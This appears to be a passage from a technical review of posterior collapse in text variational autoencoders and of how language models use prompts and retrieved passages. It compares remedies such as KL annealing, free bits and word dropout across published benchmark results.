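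The gain from conditioning on a prompt does not shrink just because the output is long. If the prompt specifies which of two words should end a letter, and nothing earlier in the letter depends on that choice, the prompt still provides the whole bit of information at the last word.

### A passage that usually agrees with memory

A retrieved passage can be redundant when a model already knows the answer from its weights, which is called parametric memory. Suppose the passage always gives the correct answer in training, and in 95 percent of cases the model also remembers that answer. In the other 5 percent, the passage names one of 1,000 equally likely alternatives. A model that ignores the passage does best by giving the remembered answer a probability of 0.95 and each alternative 0.00005. A model that uses the passage has zero loss, so the gain from using it equals the loss of the model that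 ignores it.

| Case | Share of cases | Loss without the passage (bits) | Contribution to the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage agrees with memory | 95% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Passage conflicts with memory | 5% | 14.29 | 0.71 |
| All cases | 100% | | 0.78 |

About 91 percent of the gain comes from the conflicts, so removing a small share of the data can eliminate most of the gain from reading the passage. For example, dataset builders might discard cases in which the passage contradicts a reference answer, assuming that the passage is wrong. If this removes nine in ten of the conflicts, the gain falls from 0.78 to 0.10 bits per case. If it removes all of them, the gain is zero, and the training data no longer favor using the passage over the model's memory.

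### Why training may miss a rare signal

A gain of 0.78 bits is substantial, and each conflict produces a large error for the model to learn from. The information argument therefore predicts that a model will eventually learn to use the passage, but not how soon. In 19 cases out of 20, reading the passage and recalling the answer lead to the same token, so training can strengthen whichever is easier to learn. The two lead to different tokens only in the conflicts. With 32 cases in each training batch, about a fifth of the batches contain no conflict. After the filter that removes nine in ten conflicts, about 85 percent of the batches contain none.

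Most tokens in ordinary text also give a model little reason to use distant context. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters increasingly long windows of the preceding text, and recorded the shortest window from which the model ranked the correct next token first by at least 0.2 in probability. In long documents such as government reports and book chapters, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75 to 80 percent of the tokens tested. They counted only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, so the figure may understate how often distant context matters. They conclude that standard training is skewed towards short-range dependencies.

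Networks also neglect inputs that carry no KL penalty. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, trained a network to recognise hand gestures from colour and depth images, with a connected branch for each. When they cut off the information from the depth images, the colour branch lost 63 percent of its accuracy. When they cut off the colour images, the depth branch lost only 1 percent. The network had probably missed something useful, rather than just ignoring redundant colour images, because a training method that balanced how fast it learned from each input improved accuracy on new data. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that such networks come to rely on the input they learn from fastest and do not go on to learn from the other.

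*On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) illustrates how this could happen with a constructed example. Two inputs each have three useful features, which predict the correct label with probabilities from 0.02 to 0.2. Joint training learns the most predictive features first and stops after three of the six, because the training loss is then zero. Training on each input separately would have learned all six.

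*Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) analyses a two-input network whose weights start near zero. The network first learns to use only one input, which need not be the one that lowers the loss more. In this analysis, it eventually learns to use the second input too, so the risk is that training ends before it does. All three works study networks that combine several inputs, not autoregressive decoders, but the mechanism they describe doesn't depend on a latent code.

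### An observed input alongside a latent code

Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, study a model with both kinds of input. The decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder receives an observed input c, which is free, and a code z, which carries the usual KL cost. The encoder sees both c and the output x. In their linear version, the decoder is

p(x | z, c) = N(Uz + Vc, s²I)

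where s² is the noise variance and U and V are matrices that the model learns. The best linear prediction of x from c leaves some variation unexplained. Let θ be the variance of this remainder along one of its principal directions, and β the weight on the KL term. At the global optimum, the code dimension for that direction collapses when

θ ≤ β · s²

Wang and Ziyin found the same condition for ordinary linear autoencoders, but with the total variance λ in place of the unexplained variance θ. Suppose the output is a single number with variance 4, and β and s² are both 1. If c has a correlation of 0.5 with the output, it leaves a variance of 3 unexplained, and the model uses the code. If the correlation is 0.9, c leaves only 0.76 unexplained, and the code collapses. If c equals the output, the decoder copies it and the code collapses completely. If c is independent of the output, it explains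 none of the variance, so the threshold is the same as without c.

The observed input, which has no KL penalty, explains as much of the output as it can, and the code carries some of the remainder if that remainder is large enough. At the optimum, V is the ordinary regression of the output on c for any β and s², and the encoder's mean depends only on the part of the output that this regression misses.

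Dang and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with the bottom left quarter of each image as the observed input and the other three quarters as the output. They trained separate models on images of 1, 9 and 7, for which the 16 largest values of θ summed to 6.41, 13.42 and 18.64, respectively. Fewer code dimensions collapsed as the sum rose, as predicted, in both linear and nonlinear networks. However, this is a weak test of the theory outside the linear case, because it compares only three digits, which also differ in other ways.

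The prefix of an autoregressive decoder is also an observed input that carries no penalty, so the theorem helps explain why a decoder with an informative prefix gains little from a code. It gives no similar reason to ignore a prompt, because when c includes both the prompt and the prefix, the optimum is still the full regression on everything in c.

### Predictions for decoder strength, redundancy and output length

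A stronger decoder should need a prompt at fewer positions but should still use it. Suppose the prompt determines whether the output is "aaaa" or "bbbb". A decoder that treats the letters as independent needs the prompt at all four positions and gains 2.77 nats from it. An autoregressive decoder gains 0.69 nats, all at the first letter. Improving the decoder cannot lower this further, because only the prompt determines the first letter. If stronger models neglected a prompt more often at positions like this one, redundancy could not be the cause.

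Retrieved passages are a special case because a larger model has usually memorized more facts. If those facts are correct more often, fewer training examples contain a passage that conflicts with them, so training does less to teach the model to use the passage.

One could test the effect of redundancy by training copies of a model on data with conflict rates of 5, 0.5 and 0 percent, then testing each copy on conflicts. The first two should learn to follow the passage, though the second should take longer, while training would give the third no incentive to do so. If the 5 percent model still ignored the passage after its loss had stopped falling, it would be stuck in a poor solution, and a lack of information gain could not explain this.

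As the output grows, an instruction's influence should fade only as fast as the text reveals what the instruction asked for. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) measured such a decline in *Production and Perception in LLMs*. They had Llama-3.1-8B write poems on 1,089 topics, then recomputed the probability of each token with a prompt that asked the model to rate a poem instead of writing one. This changed a token's probability by 0.034 on average, compared with 0.010 for a reworded request to write. Their fitted curve for the request to rate falls from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth. Four other models also showed a decline, although in two of them the effect of the request to rate did not fall to the level of mere rewording. Redundancy between the prompt and the text would explain such a decline, since the request matters less once a poem is under way.

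Redundancy cannot be the only reason for such declines. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, placed the same Wikipedia text after two different prompts and measured how far apart the network's internal states remained. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^−0.55 to t^−0.7, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. It also shrank, though more slowly, in untrained networks, which cannot have learned which inputs are redundant. Xiang attributes the decline to dilution, in which a prompt of fixed length receives a smaller share of the network's attention as the text grows.

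Xiang also proves that, for a fixed continuation and under certain conditions on the network, the prompt's influence on the next token eventually vanishes. In the trained network where Xiang checked the constants, the bound becomes informative only at lengths far beyond ten million tokens, so it places no useful limit on the prompt's influence in ordinary outputs. A smaller experiment fits the redundancy account better. After 512 tokens of free generation, a classifier given only the recent text could still identify the prompt's language with 81 to 84 percent accuracy (chance is 50 percent), but it could no longer detect changes of detail or phrasing. The generated text had preserved the language while the prompt's trace in the internal states was fading.

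Redundancy and dilution make different predictions for an instruction that the text does not reveal, such as a request to end with a particular word. The gain from this instruction does not shrink before the last word, so only dilution gives a reason for compliance to fall as answers get longer. Another test is to start the answer with text that breaks the instruction, such as three sentences of English after a request for French. The instruction is then highly informative, but few training examples look like this, so models should fail more often than when they write the whole answer themselves.

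## How collapse sets in during training, and whether annealing prevents it

A latent code carries almost no information when training starts, so ignoring it does not hurt the decoder's predictions at first. In the earliest experiments on text, the decoder almost never started using the code later.

### The first text autoencoder

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) built a variational autoencoder for sentences. Its encoder and decoder were both LSTMs, recurrent networks that process one word at a time and carry a running summary of the earlier ones. The researchers wanted the code to capture properties of the whole sentence, such as topic and style. But under nearly every setting they tried, the encoder's output became equal to the prior and the rate fell to zero, which left an ordinary language model. Feeding the code into the decoder at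 every word made little difference.

They argue that the decoder initially learns to ignore the code because sampling adds noise to it and an LSTM is sensitive to small changes in its internal state. The decoder improves by modelling the words directly instead. After that, almost no gradient (the signal that determines how training changes each weight) passes between decoder and encoder. The encoder affects reconstruction only through the decoder's response to the code, so without that response, it receives no training signal from reconstruction. Meanwhile, responding to a code that is pure noise would not improve the decoder's predictions.

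The KL term keeps pulling the encoder towards the prior. For a code dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it pulls μ towards 0 with strength μ, and σ towards 1 with strength 1/σ − σ, which is about 2(1 − σ) when σ is close to 1. Once the reconstruction signal is gone, small deviations of σ from 1 therefore decay twice as fast as deviations of μ from 0. *λ-VAE* recommends σ as the more reliable early sign of collapse.

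Bowman and colleagues call the result a stable equilibrium. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) reports something similar in a network for solving visual puzzles, where parts of the code whose KL had fallen to zero never recovered. Keeping the KL above a minimum did not help, possibly because the network learned too slowly to use the information.

### KL annealing and word dropout

One of the two remedies Bowman and colleagues tried was KL annealing. The weight on the KL term starts at zero, so the encoder can put information into the code without penalty, and then rises to one, where the objective is the ordinary ELBO. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper sentences, the value of the KL term typically spiked while its weight was small, dropped sharply as the weight increased, and then rose slowly as the model learned to pack more information into the code.

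Word dropout weakens the decoder during training by replacing a random share of the earlier words it receives with a marker for an unknown word. If word dropout replaces all of them, the decoder can use only the code and the number of words it has produced. Ordinary dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the word vectors, did not make the decoder use the code.

The table gives their test results in nats per sentence. The autoencoder's total is the negative ELBO, which can overstate its true loss, while the language model's loss is exact.

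| Decoder | Model | Rate | Reconstruction loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees earlier words | Language model | – | 100 | 100 |
| Sees earlier words | Autoencoder | 2 | 99 | 101 |
| Sees no earlier words | Language model | – | 135 | 135 |
| Sees no earlier words | Autoencoder | 15 | 110 | 125 |

When the decoder could see the earlier words, the code reduced reconstruction loss by 1 nat, but its rate added 2 nats to the total loss. When the decoder could not see them, the code reduced reconstruction loss by 25 nats and its rate added 15. This fits the coding argument, in which using the code lowers total loss only for information that the decoder cannot get from the prefix with less added loss. The model with the 2-nat rate also did not have the lowest total loss. Bowman and colleagues had restricted their search to models with a non-trivial rate, and models trained without annealing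 and word dropout reliably collapsed and did as well as the plain language model.

Partial word dropout gave the most useful text generator. On a corpus of about 80 million sentences from books, the rate rose and the total loss worsened as the decoder received fewer of the earlier words. When the decoder received all of them, the most likely sentences for different codes were stock phrases such as "thank you," he said. When it received 75 percent, the sentences were longer and more varied, and when it received none, they were no longer grammatical.

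The code also helped when the decoder had no prefix to rely on. Bowman and colleagues trained models to write sentences from right to left, then had them fill in the last fifth of each sentence, so the models had to generate the missing words first. The plain language model fell back on common endings. A simple classifier distinguished completed sentences from real ones with accuracy 28.3 percentage points above chance for the language model and 22.4 for the autoencoder. Part of the difference comes from the search procedure, which limited the language model to its 15 most likely choices for the sentence's last word.

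### When the encoder lags behind

He et al. investigated whether collapse results from a difference in how fast the encoder and decoder learn. The ELBO equals log p(x) minus the divergence of the encoder's output from the model's posterior. The encoder affects only the divergence, so it is trained only to match that posterior. The decoder affects both terms. Increasing log p(x) can favour a decoder that uses the code, which moves the model's posterior away from the prior. But if the encoder's output still equals the prior, this increases the divergence, and minimizing the divergence pulls the posterior back towards the prior.

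To watch this happen, they generated 20,000 sequences of ten tokens from a hidden two-dimensional variable and trained a small LSTM autoencoder with a one-dimensional code. For 500 of the sequences, they plotted the mean of the model's posterior against the mean of the encoder's output. All the points began at the origin. In ordinary training, the posterior means then spread out because the decoder had begun to use the code, but the encoder's means stayed near zero. The posterior means later moved back to zero, and the model collapsed.

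Their remedy trains the encoder first:

1. Update only the encoder until the ELBO stops improving, which usually takes 30 to 100 updates.
2. Update the decoder once.
3. Repeat until the estimated mutual information between code and text stops rising on held-out data, then return to ordinary training.

Ordinary training usually resumed within five epochs (passes through the data). On the synthetic sequences, the encoder's means now followed the posterior's. Simply raising the encoder's learning rate did not work. At two to six times the decoder's rate, models of Yelp reviews still collapsed, and at eight times or more, training became unstable.

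The next table shows results on Yahoo questions and answers and on the Yelp reviews, in nats per text. The estimated loss approximates −log p(x) by averaging over 500 sampled codes, which is more accurate than using the ELBO.

| Training | Yahoo rate | Yahoo −ELBO | Yahoo estimated loss | Yelp rate | Yelp −ELBO | Yelp estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | – | 328.0 | 328.0 | – | 358.1 | 358.1 |
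| Ordinary | 0.0 | 329.1 | 329.0 | 0.0 | 358.5 | 358.3 |
| Annealing | 0.0 | 328.8 | 328.6 | 0.0 | 358.1 | 357.9 |
| Encoder first | 5.6 | 329.8 | 328.2 | 3.4 | 357.9 | 356.9 |
| Encoder first, with annealing | 5.7 | 328.4 | 326.7 | 3.8 | 357.2 | 355.9 |

Annealing alone ended at a rate of zero on both datasets. Encoder-first training kept the code in use without annealing, and combining the two gave the lowest estimated loss in the table. Encoder-first training took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training on Yahoo and 3.7 times as long on Yelp. Most of the encoder updates seem to be necessary. The rate on Yelp was 1.1 nats with ten encoder updates before each decoder update, compared with 3.6 nats with thirty.

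He and colleagues also found that a high rate during annealing does not always mean that the model is using the code. On Yelp, the rate rose early in the annealing run while the mutual information stayed small. Nearly all of the rate came from the mismatch between the prior and the encoder's average output. When the KL weight rises, the encoder can remove this mismatch by returning to the prior, with little effect on reconstruction. The early spike that Bowman and colleagues observed may therefore have contained less information than its height suggests.

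Annealing failed in the table with a schedule that raised the weight from 0.1 to 1 over ten epochs, but other schedules can prevent collapse. In further runs, He and colleagues raised the weight from zero over a set number of training steps. With 30,000 steps, the final rates were 0.0 nats on Yahoo and 0.2 on Yelp. With 120,000 steps, they were 7.8 and 2.7. The slow schedules also gave a slightly lower estimated loss than encoder-first training alone (327.5 against 328.0 on Yahoo), though not lower than the combination. The right schedule differs between datasets and has to be found by trial.

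### Repeating the schedule

Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, describe the decoder as having two routes to each word, one through the code and one through the prefix. If the code is poor when the decoder starts learning, the decoder learns to rely on the prefix alone. To prevent this, they anneal repeatedly, by default in four cycles. In each cycle, the KL weight rises from zero to one during the first half and stays at one for the second. Each new cycle therefore starts with an encoder that has already learned something under the full objective.

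On the Penn Treebank, this raised the final rate from 0.9 to 2.0 nats, while the negative ELBO improved slightly, from 102.6 to 102.5. To test whether the benefit came only from a lower average weight, Fu and colleagues also trained a model whose weight rose once and stopped at 0.5. Its rate was 9.6 nats, but its negative ELBO was much worse, at 107.0.

They also tested the schedule on telephone conversations, giving the decoder the conversation so far as well as a code. Repeated annealing raised the rate from 0.3 to 4.1 nats. In their example, one speaker talks about going to a public university. The model trained with a single annealing run replies with variations on "i'm not sure" whatever the code, while the model trained with repeated annealing gives replies ranging from "yes" to a remark about the biggest problem the second speaker has seen.

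Li, He and colleagues (2019) got less favourable results when they retested repeated annealing in *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text*. They compared schedules by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. Single annealing ended at a rate of zero on both the Penn Treebank and Yahoo. Repeated annealing kept 1.4 and 2.8 nats in the code but fitted the text worse, raising perplexity from 101.4 to 109.0 on the Penn Treebank and from 61.2 to 66.9 on Yahoo. Even the collapsed model in this retest had a better ELBO on the Penn Treebank than either model Fu and colleagues reported, so the improvement they found may partly reflect a weak baseline.

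Bohan Li and colleagues also tried starting with an encoder pretrained as part of an ordinary autoencoder, without a KL term. When they switched to the full ELBO, the code collapsed immediately. They conclude that the ELBO's gradient leads towards collapse even from an informative encoder. But the decoder had not yet learned to use the code, so the full KL penalty applied before the code could improve reconstruction. When they combined the pretrained encoder with annealing, the final rate was 1.0 nat and perplexity fell to 97.7.

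Later projects have usually combined annealing with another technique. *Optimus* (2020), a large text autoencoder, used ten annealing cycles, kept the KL weight at zero for the first half of each, and stopped penalising any code dimension whose KL was already below a threshold. *E-MoE* (2026) includes in its comparison a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Despite annealing, the rate of its latent code fell to about 0.14 nats per token. The paper calls this close to collapse, although over a 128-token text that is about 18 nats, more than in any of the LSTM models above.

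### Adding a code to a pretrained language model

If the decoder is already a trained language model, it can predict the data without the code from the first step. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, studied this case. A model may solve the same kind of problem in several ways, for example by adding a list of numbers from left to right or in pairs. They wanted a code z that selects the strategy. A "router" r(z | x) proposes codes for a problem x, a generator g(y | x, z) writes the solution y, and an encoder q(z | x, y), needed only in training, infers the code from a finished solution. The standard objective is

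E[log g(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ r(z | x))

The router takes the place of the prior. The router, encoder and generator all start from the pretrained model, whose distribution over solutions is p(y | x). If the generator outputs p(y | x) for every code, and the encoder matches the router, the objective is already at its maximum. Training starts close to this state, so the objective does little to move the model away from it.

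Altabaa and Lafferty tested this on six kinds of problem, including sorting and base conversion, with three strategies for each. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on solutions that mixed the strategies. They then froze these base models and trained the new parts on samples from them, without strategy labels. To test the code, they used the same value on two problems of the same kind and checked whether both solutions followed the same strategy. If the generator ignored the code and chose the three strategies equally often, the two solutions would follow the same strategy a third of the time.

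With the standard objective, the solutions remained valid, but the KL between encoder and router collapsed and the strategies matched poorly. Yet simple classifiers could predict the strategy from the base model's internal activations, so the information was available.

Their remedy divides the reconstruction loss by the base model's average loss, so the result measures the fraction of that loss that remains once the code is known. It also gives more weight to tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, because strategies often diverge at those tokens.

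For example, suppose every solution has 20 tokens. The first token reveals which of three equally likely strategies the solution follows and has a loss of log 3 = 1.10 nats, while each of the other tokens has a loss of 0.01. The first token accounts for 85 percent of the total loss, or almost all of it when the tokens are weighted in proportion to their surprise. A code that identifies the strategy then reduces the rescaled reconstruction loss from 1 to nearly 0, but adds a KL penalty of β × 1.10, where β is the weight on the KL term. At β = 1 the code adds slightly more loss than it removes, but at β = 0.1 it adds only 0.11.

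The new objective recovered codes that selected the same strategy across different problems, and the solutions stayed valid. When the least surprising tokens were given more weight, the codes became less consistent. Altabaa and Lafferty also ran 504 tests on base models started from random weights, with β at 1, 0.1 or 0.01 and either constant or rising during training. In the runs that covered all six kinds of problem, the standard objective did poorly at every β, while the new one worked when β was small enough. The problems are synthetic, and Altabaa and Lafferty leave open whether the method would find strategies in ordinary reasoning.

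Their own theory shows that optimality cannot explain all of the standard objective's failures. With a weight of β on the KL term, the loss equals

H(Y | X) − (1 − β) · I(Y; Z | X) + mismatch terms

where the mismatch terms are never negative. At β = 1 the information term disappears, so an informative code can at best tie with an unused one. Below 1, the loss rewards information in the code. Poor results at β = 0.1 and 0.01 therefore suggest that training stayed near its starting point, or that the code captured something other than the strategy. A third possibility is that averaging the reconstruction loss over tokens made the KL penalty larger in effect than β suggests.

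### Whether collapse is a local or a global optimum

He and colleagues call collapse a local optimum, which implies that better models exist. Their results support this when models are compared by likelihood. The best model that used its code had a lower estimated loss than the plain language model, by 1.3 nats on Yahoo and 2.2 nats on Yelp.

Results are mixed on the ELBO, the quantity that training maximises. The right comparison is again the plain language model, which a fully collapsed autoencoder can reproduce exactly. Encoder-first training with annealing reached a negative ELBO of 328.4 on Yahoo, worse than the plain model's 328.0, and 357.2 on Yelp, better than the plain model's 358.1. On the Penn Treebank, the pretrained encoder with annealing reached 100.7, compared with about 101.1 for a plain model, converted from its perplexity. All these differences are under a nat, and the plain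 model's loss varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats on Yahoo and 0.6 on Yelp. The results are also measured on test data, whereas the optimum is defined on the training data.

The coding argument predicts such small differences for a strong decoder. It also predicts that a more accurate encoder should make the code more worth using. The comparison by He and colleagues includes an older method that refines the encoder's output separately for each sentence. With annealing, this method reached a negative ELBO of 327.8 on Yahoo and 356.2 on Yelp, the best on both datasets, but it takes about ten times as long to train as an ordinary autoencoder.

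The ELBO can also rank models in the wrong order. Bohan Li and colleagues' best model on the Penn Treebank combined a pretrained encoder, annealing and free bits. The free bits method, which Pelsmaeker and Aziz also favour, removes the penalty on information below a set minimum. The model had a rate of 5.0 nats and a perplexity of 96.2, compared with 101.4 for the collapsed model. Yet its negative ELBO was worse, at 101.9 against 101.3. The perplexities imply that its true loss was about 1.2 nats lower, but its negative ELBO also includes roughly 1.8 nats of encoder mismatch.

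Training can settle in a state where the decoder still uses the code. On Yahoo, the rate stayed at 5.6 nats after encoder-first training returned to the ordinary procedure, even though that model's ELBO was worse than the collapsed model's. The early steps of a run therefore partly determine where it settles, which is why a slow annealing schedule can work. Still, Li, Zhang and colleagues, who derived a threshold for collapse from the variance of the data, are right that collapse is "not merely an artifact of optimization dynamics". Once annealing ends and the KL weight is back at one, a strong decoder gains at most a little from using the code, and on some datasets it loses a little.

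## Trials of free bits, skip connections and weakened decoders

A slow enough annealing schedule can keep a decoder using its code, but researchers have to find the right speed by trial and error for each dataset. Other remedies change the objective, the network or how much of the prefix the decoder can access. A remedy can raise the rate without putting any information into the code. It can also fill the code with information that the decoder never uses, or that researchers didn't want, such as the first word of each sentence.

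### Free bits

Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, proposed free bits as an alternative to annealing. They divide the code into groups of dimensions and minimise

D + Σⱼ max(r, Rⱼ)

D is the reconstruction loss, Rⱼ is the KL divergence of group j averaged over the current training batch, and r is the floor. If r is 0.5 nats, groups with KLs of 0.2 and 0.4 each add 0.5 to the loss. The encoder can therefore put up to 0.5 nats into each group without raising the KL penalty, which increases one-for-one with any KL above that.

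Each group has its own floor, so a group that carries a lot of information can't use up the allowance of the others. Positive floors led an image model with 24 layers of codes to use more of those layers. Kingma and colleagues tried floors up to 8 nats on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and those from 0.125 to 2 nats clearly improved the fit.

Free bits stops the KL term from pulling the encoder towards the prior when the KL is below a set floor, but it doesn't make the decoder use the code. If the decoder ignores the code, the reconstruction term gives the encoder no gradient either, so the code stays as it is. This may be why a minimum KL didn't reactivate the unused parts of the code in the visual-puzzle network.

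A KL term at the free-bits floor is also poor evidence that the latent code carries information about the text. An encoder that shifts its mean by the same amount for every sentence raises the KL without encoding anything about the sentence. Ordinary training would remove this shift, but free bits does not penalize KL below the floor. The floor also applies to the average over a batch, so the encoder can meet it by encoding a few texts in detail and the rest not at all.

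Another practical drawback of the objective is that the weight on a group's KL jumps from zero to one as the KL crosses the floor. In *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs*, Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019) found training with free bits difficult and sensitive to its settings. Chen and colleagues smoothed the jump by multiplying the KL term by a weight between 0 and 1 that changes gradually. This weight falls in steps of 10 percent while the rate is below its target, and rises again once the rate is about 5 percent above the target.

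### Fixed weights and target rates

A simpler way to reduce the penalty on information is to keep the KL weight β below 1 throughout training, so that the model minimises D + βR. However, β is hard to choose. Along Alemi and colleagues' line of best achievable models, D = H − R, the loss is H − (1 − β)R, which is lowest at the highest rate on the line when β = 0.99 and at a rate of zero when β = 1.01. In real models the line bends at high rates, which makes intermediate rates possible, but where it is nearly straight, a small change in β can still change the rate a lot.

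Many of Razavi and colleagues' attempts with fixed weights on CIFAR-10 ended in either a collapsed code or a very large rate. Results also vary between runs. Pelsmaeker and Aziz reproduce figures from He and colleagues for a weight of 0.4 on Yahoo text, where the rate averaged 6.3 nats (standard deviation 1.7) and the number of active units averaged 8.0 (standard deviation 5.2).

Pelsmaeker and Aziz's own method, minimum desired rate, sets the rate and lets training find the weight. It maximises the ELBO subject to the constraint that R exceeds a target r. To handle the constraint, they add a multiplier u, which cannot be negative:

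ELBO − u(r − R)

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to raise this quantity and adjusts u to lower it. As a result, u grows while the rate is below the target and shrinks when the rate is above it. Since the ELBO is −D − R, the expression equals

−D − (1 − u)R − ur

The method is therefore equivalent to multiplying the KL term by 1 − u, which changes at every step. Its only setting is the target rate, while the version with gradual changes has three more.

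The multiplier u has no upper limit. If it exceeds 1, the weight on the KL term becomes negative and the objective rewards a higher KL, which free bits never does. This may explain why, when Pelsmaeker and Aziz set targets of 10, 20 and 30 nats, minimum desired rate reached them within a few epochs while free bits had difficulty reaching the higher ones. Perplexity was nearly the same for both methods at every target, and it worsened quickly above 20 nats. The encoder can also raise the KL with a constant shift that carries no information, so a model can reach the target even if its decoder ignores the code.

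### The comparison on the Penn Treebank

Pelsmaeker and Aziz compared these methods on the Penn Treebank with the same small recurrent decoder. They tuned each method to minimise the estimated loss on validation data, using 25 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. In each round, they trained a model until it stopped improving. They then trained five models with the best settings.

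The table gives validation averages. Rate and negative ELBO are in nats per sentence. The accuracy gap is the accuracy with the sentence's own code minus the accuracy with a code from the prior, in percentage points. Annealed word dropout hides all earlier words at first and gradually restores them. InfoVAE combines a lower KL weight with a penalty on the mismatch between the prior and the encoder's average output.

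| Method | Rate | −ELBO | Perplexity | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | – | – | 107.1 | – |
| No treatment | 0.0 | 118.4 | 105.7 | 0.0 |
| Annealed word dropout | 0.0 | 117.6 | 102.5 | 0.0 |
| KL annealing | 3.3 | 118.6 | 103.7 | 6.0 |
| InfoVAE | 4.3 | 117.8 | 100.8 | 5.2 |
| Free bits | 5.0 | 118.3 | 101.9 | 5.8 |
| Minimum desired rate | 5.0 | 118.5 | 102.1 | 6.2 |
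| Fixed KL weight of 0.66 | 5.3 | 118.3 | 101.7 | 6.1 |
| Free bits with gradual changes | 6.4 | 118.4 | 101.0 | 7.0 |

Although the rates range from 0 to 6.4, the negative ELBOs differ by only 1 nat, and the model with the best ELBO ignores its code. The coding argument predicts this small difference for a strong decoder.

Perplexity is no better at showing whether the decoder uses the code. Free bits lowered it by 3.8 points compared with no treatment, but annealed word dropout lowered it by 3.2 points even though its rate was zero. Hiding words probably improved the decoder by reducing overfitting on a small dataset. The standard deviation between runs was 0.8 for free bits and 0.6 for word dropout, so the two methods are hard to tell apart by perplexity. The accuracy gap separates them clearly, because the decoder predicts better with the right code in every model with a positive rate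 but not in the two with a rate of zero.

Annealed word dropout failed. The decoder had to rely on the code while all the words were hidden, but once they returned, it went back to predicting from the prefix. Ordinary word dropout, which hides words throughout training, also ended with a negligible rate.

Annealing kept 3.3 nats in the code here but none in He and colleagues' runs on the larger Yahoo and Yelp datasets. Pelsmaeker and Aziz don't explain the difference, but schedule length is a likely reason. They chose an increment of 0.00002 by search. If they applied it at every update, the KL weight took 50,000 updates to reach one, or about 76 passes through the 42,000 sentences in batches of 64. He and colleagues' failed schedule lasted ten passes, and their slower schedules kept the code in use. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because Bohan Li and colleagues' annealing run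 collapsed even on the smaller Penn Treebank. Text length may also matter, since Yahoo and Yelp texts average 78 and 96 words and Penn Treebank sentences average 22.

Minimum desired rate also worked on the larger datasets without a new hyperparameter search. With a target of 5 nats, it reached an estimated loss of 328.1 nats on Yahoo and 357.5 on Yelp, compared with 328.9 and 358.3 for untreated models. Encoder-first training with annealing did about 1.5 nats better on both but is much slower. Pelsmaeker and Aziz recommend minimum desired rate, their own method, mainly for convenience.

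### Less noise in the code

*λ-VAE* changes how the model draws a code. Ordinarily, the code is the encoder's mean μ plus its standard deviation σ times random noise ε. The new rule is

z = μ + σ^λ · ε

with an exponent λ of at least 1. When σ is below 1, raising it to a higher power makes the noise smaller, but the KL term still uses the original σ. For example, if σ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the decoder receives a code with a noise level of 0.25. The KL term charges 0.32 nats for the spread of the code, while the true charge at that noise level would be 0.92. This is a discount on information, as with a lower KL weight, and the quantity that training maximises is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on log p(x).

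The rule also multiplies the reconstruction gradient for σ by λσ^(λ−1). With λ = 2, the gradient nearly doubles for a dimension close to collapse, stays the same at σ = 0.5 and weakens below that. This pulls all dimensions towards a similar spread, which *λ-VAE* calls variance equalisation. The rule reduced the number of collapsed dimensions from 16 to 1 on handwritten digits and from 13 to 0 on Omniglot. Reconstruction of CIFAR-10 images improved by 0.33 bits per dimension, though some gain is expected when the decoder receives a less noisy code.

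If the decoder completely ignores a dimension, the reconstruction gradient for that dimension is zero, and multiplying it by λ changes nothing. Variance equalisation can therefore protect a code that the decoder still uses a little, but it does not directly make the decoder resume using a code it has stopped using. The main benchmarks are images, and the argument does not guarantee the same gains for text.

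### Priors that rule out a zero rate

Razavi and colleagues leave the ELBO unchanged and choose a prior and an encoder that can never match. The smallest possible KL divergence between them is δ, the committed rate. In the simplest version, the prior has variance 1 and the encoder a fixed variance of, say, 0.25. Even with a mean of zero, each dimension then has a KL of

½(0.25 − log 0.25 − 1) = 0.32 nats

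and a code with 16 dimensions has a rate of at least 5.1 nats.

This forces up the rate but not the information, because an encoder that gives every sentence a mean of zero already meets the minimum. The committed rate does reduce how much each added nat of information raises the rate. If the encoder moves one mean to +m for half of the texts and to −m for the other half, the rate rises by m²/2 and, for small m, the code gains about m²/(2σ²) nats of information. With σ² = 0.25, each nat of information therefore adds only a quarter of a nat to the rate, compared with a full nat in an ordinary autoencoder close to collapse, where σ² is near 1.

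For sequences, Razavi and colleagues use a separate code for each step. The prior makes each code resemble the one before it: zₜ is α times zₜ₋₁ plus noise. The encoder has to draw the codes independently, so it cannot reproduce this correlation. For a sequence of n steps, with a separate αₖ for each dimension k of the code, the rate is at least

½ Σₖ [(n − 2) log(1 + αₖ²) − log(1 − αₖ²)]

Their derivation reaches this minimum when all means are zero and the variances don't depend on the text. An encoder that gives every text the same distribution can therefore satisfy the bound exactly.

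The experiments suggest that the models did better than that. Razavi and colleagues trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large collection of sentences. Its code had two dimensions per token, with α set to 0.2 and 0.4. The measured rate was 0.2 nats per token, above the formula's minimum of about 0.09. The ELBO fully penalizes any rate above the minimum, so the extra rate probably improved predictions enough to offset the penalty.

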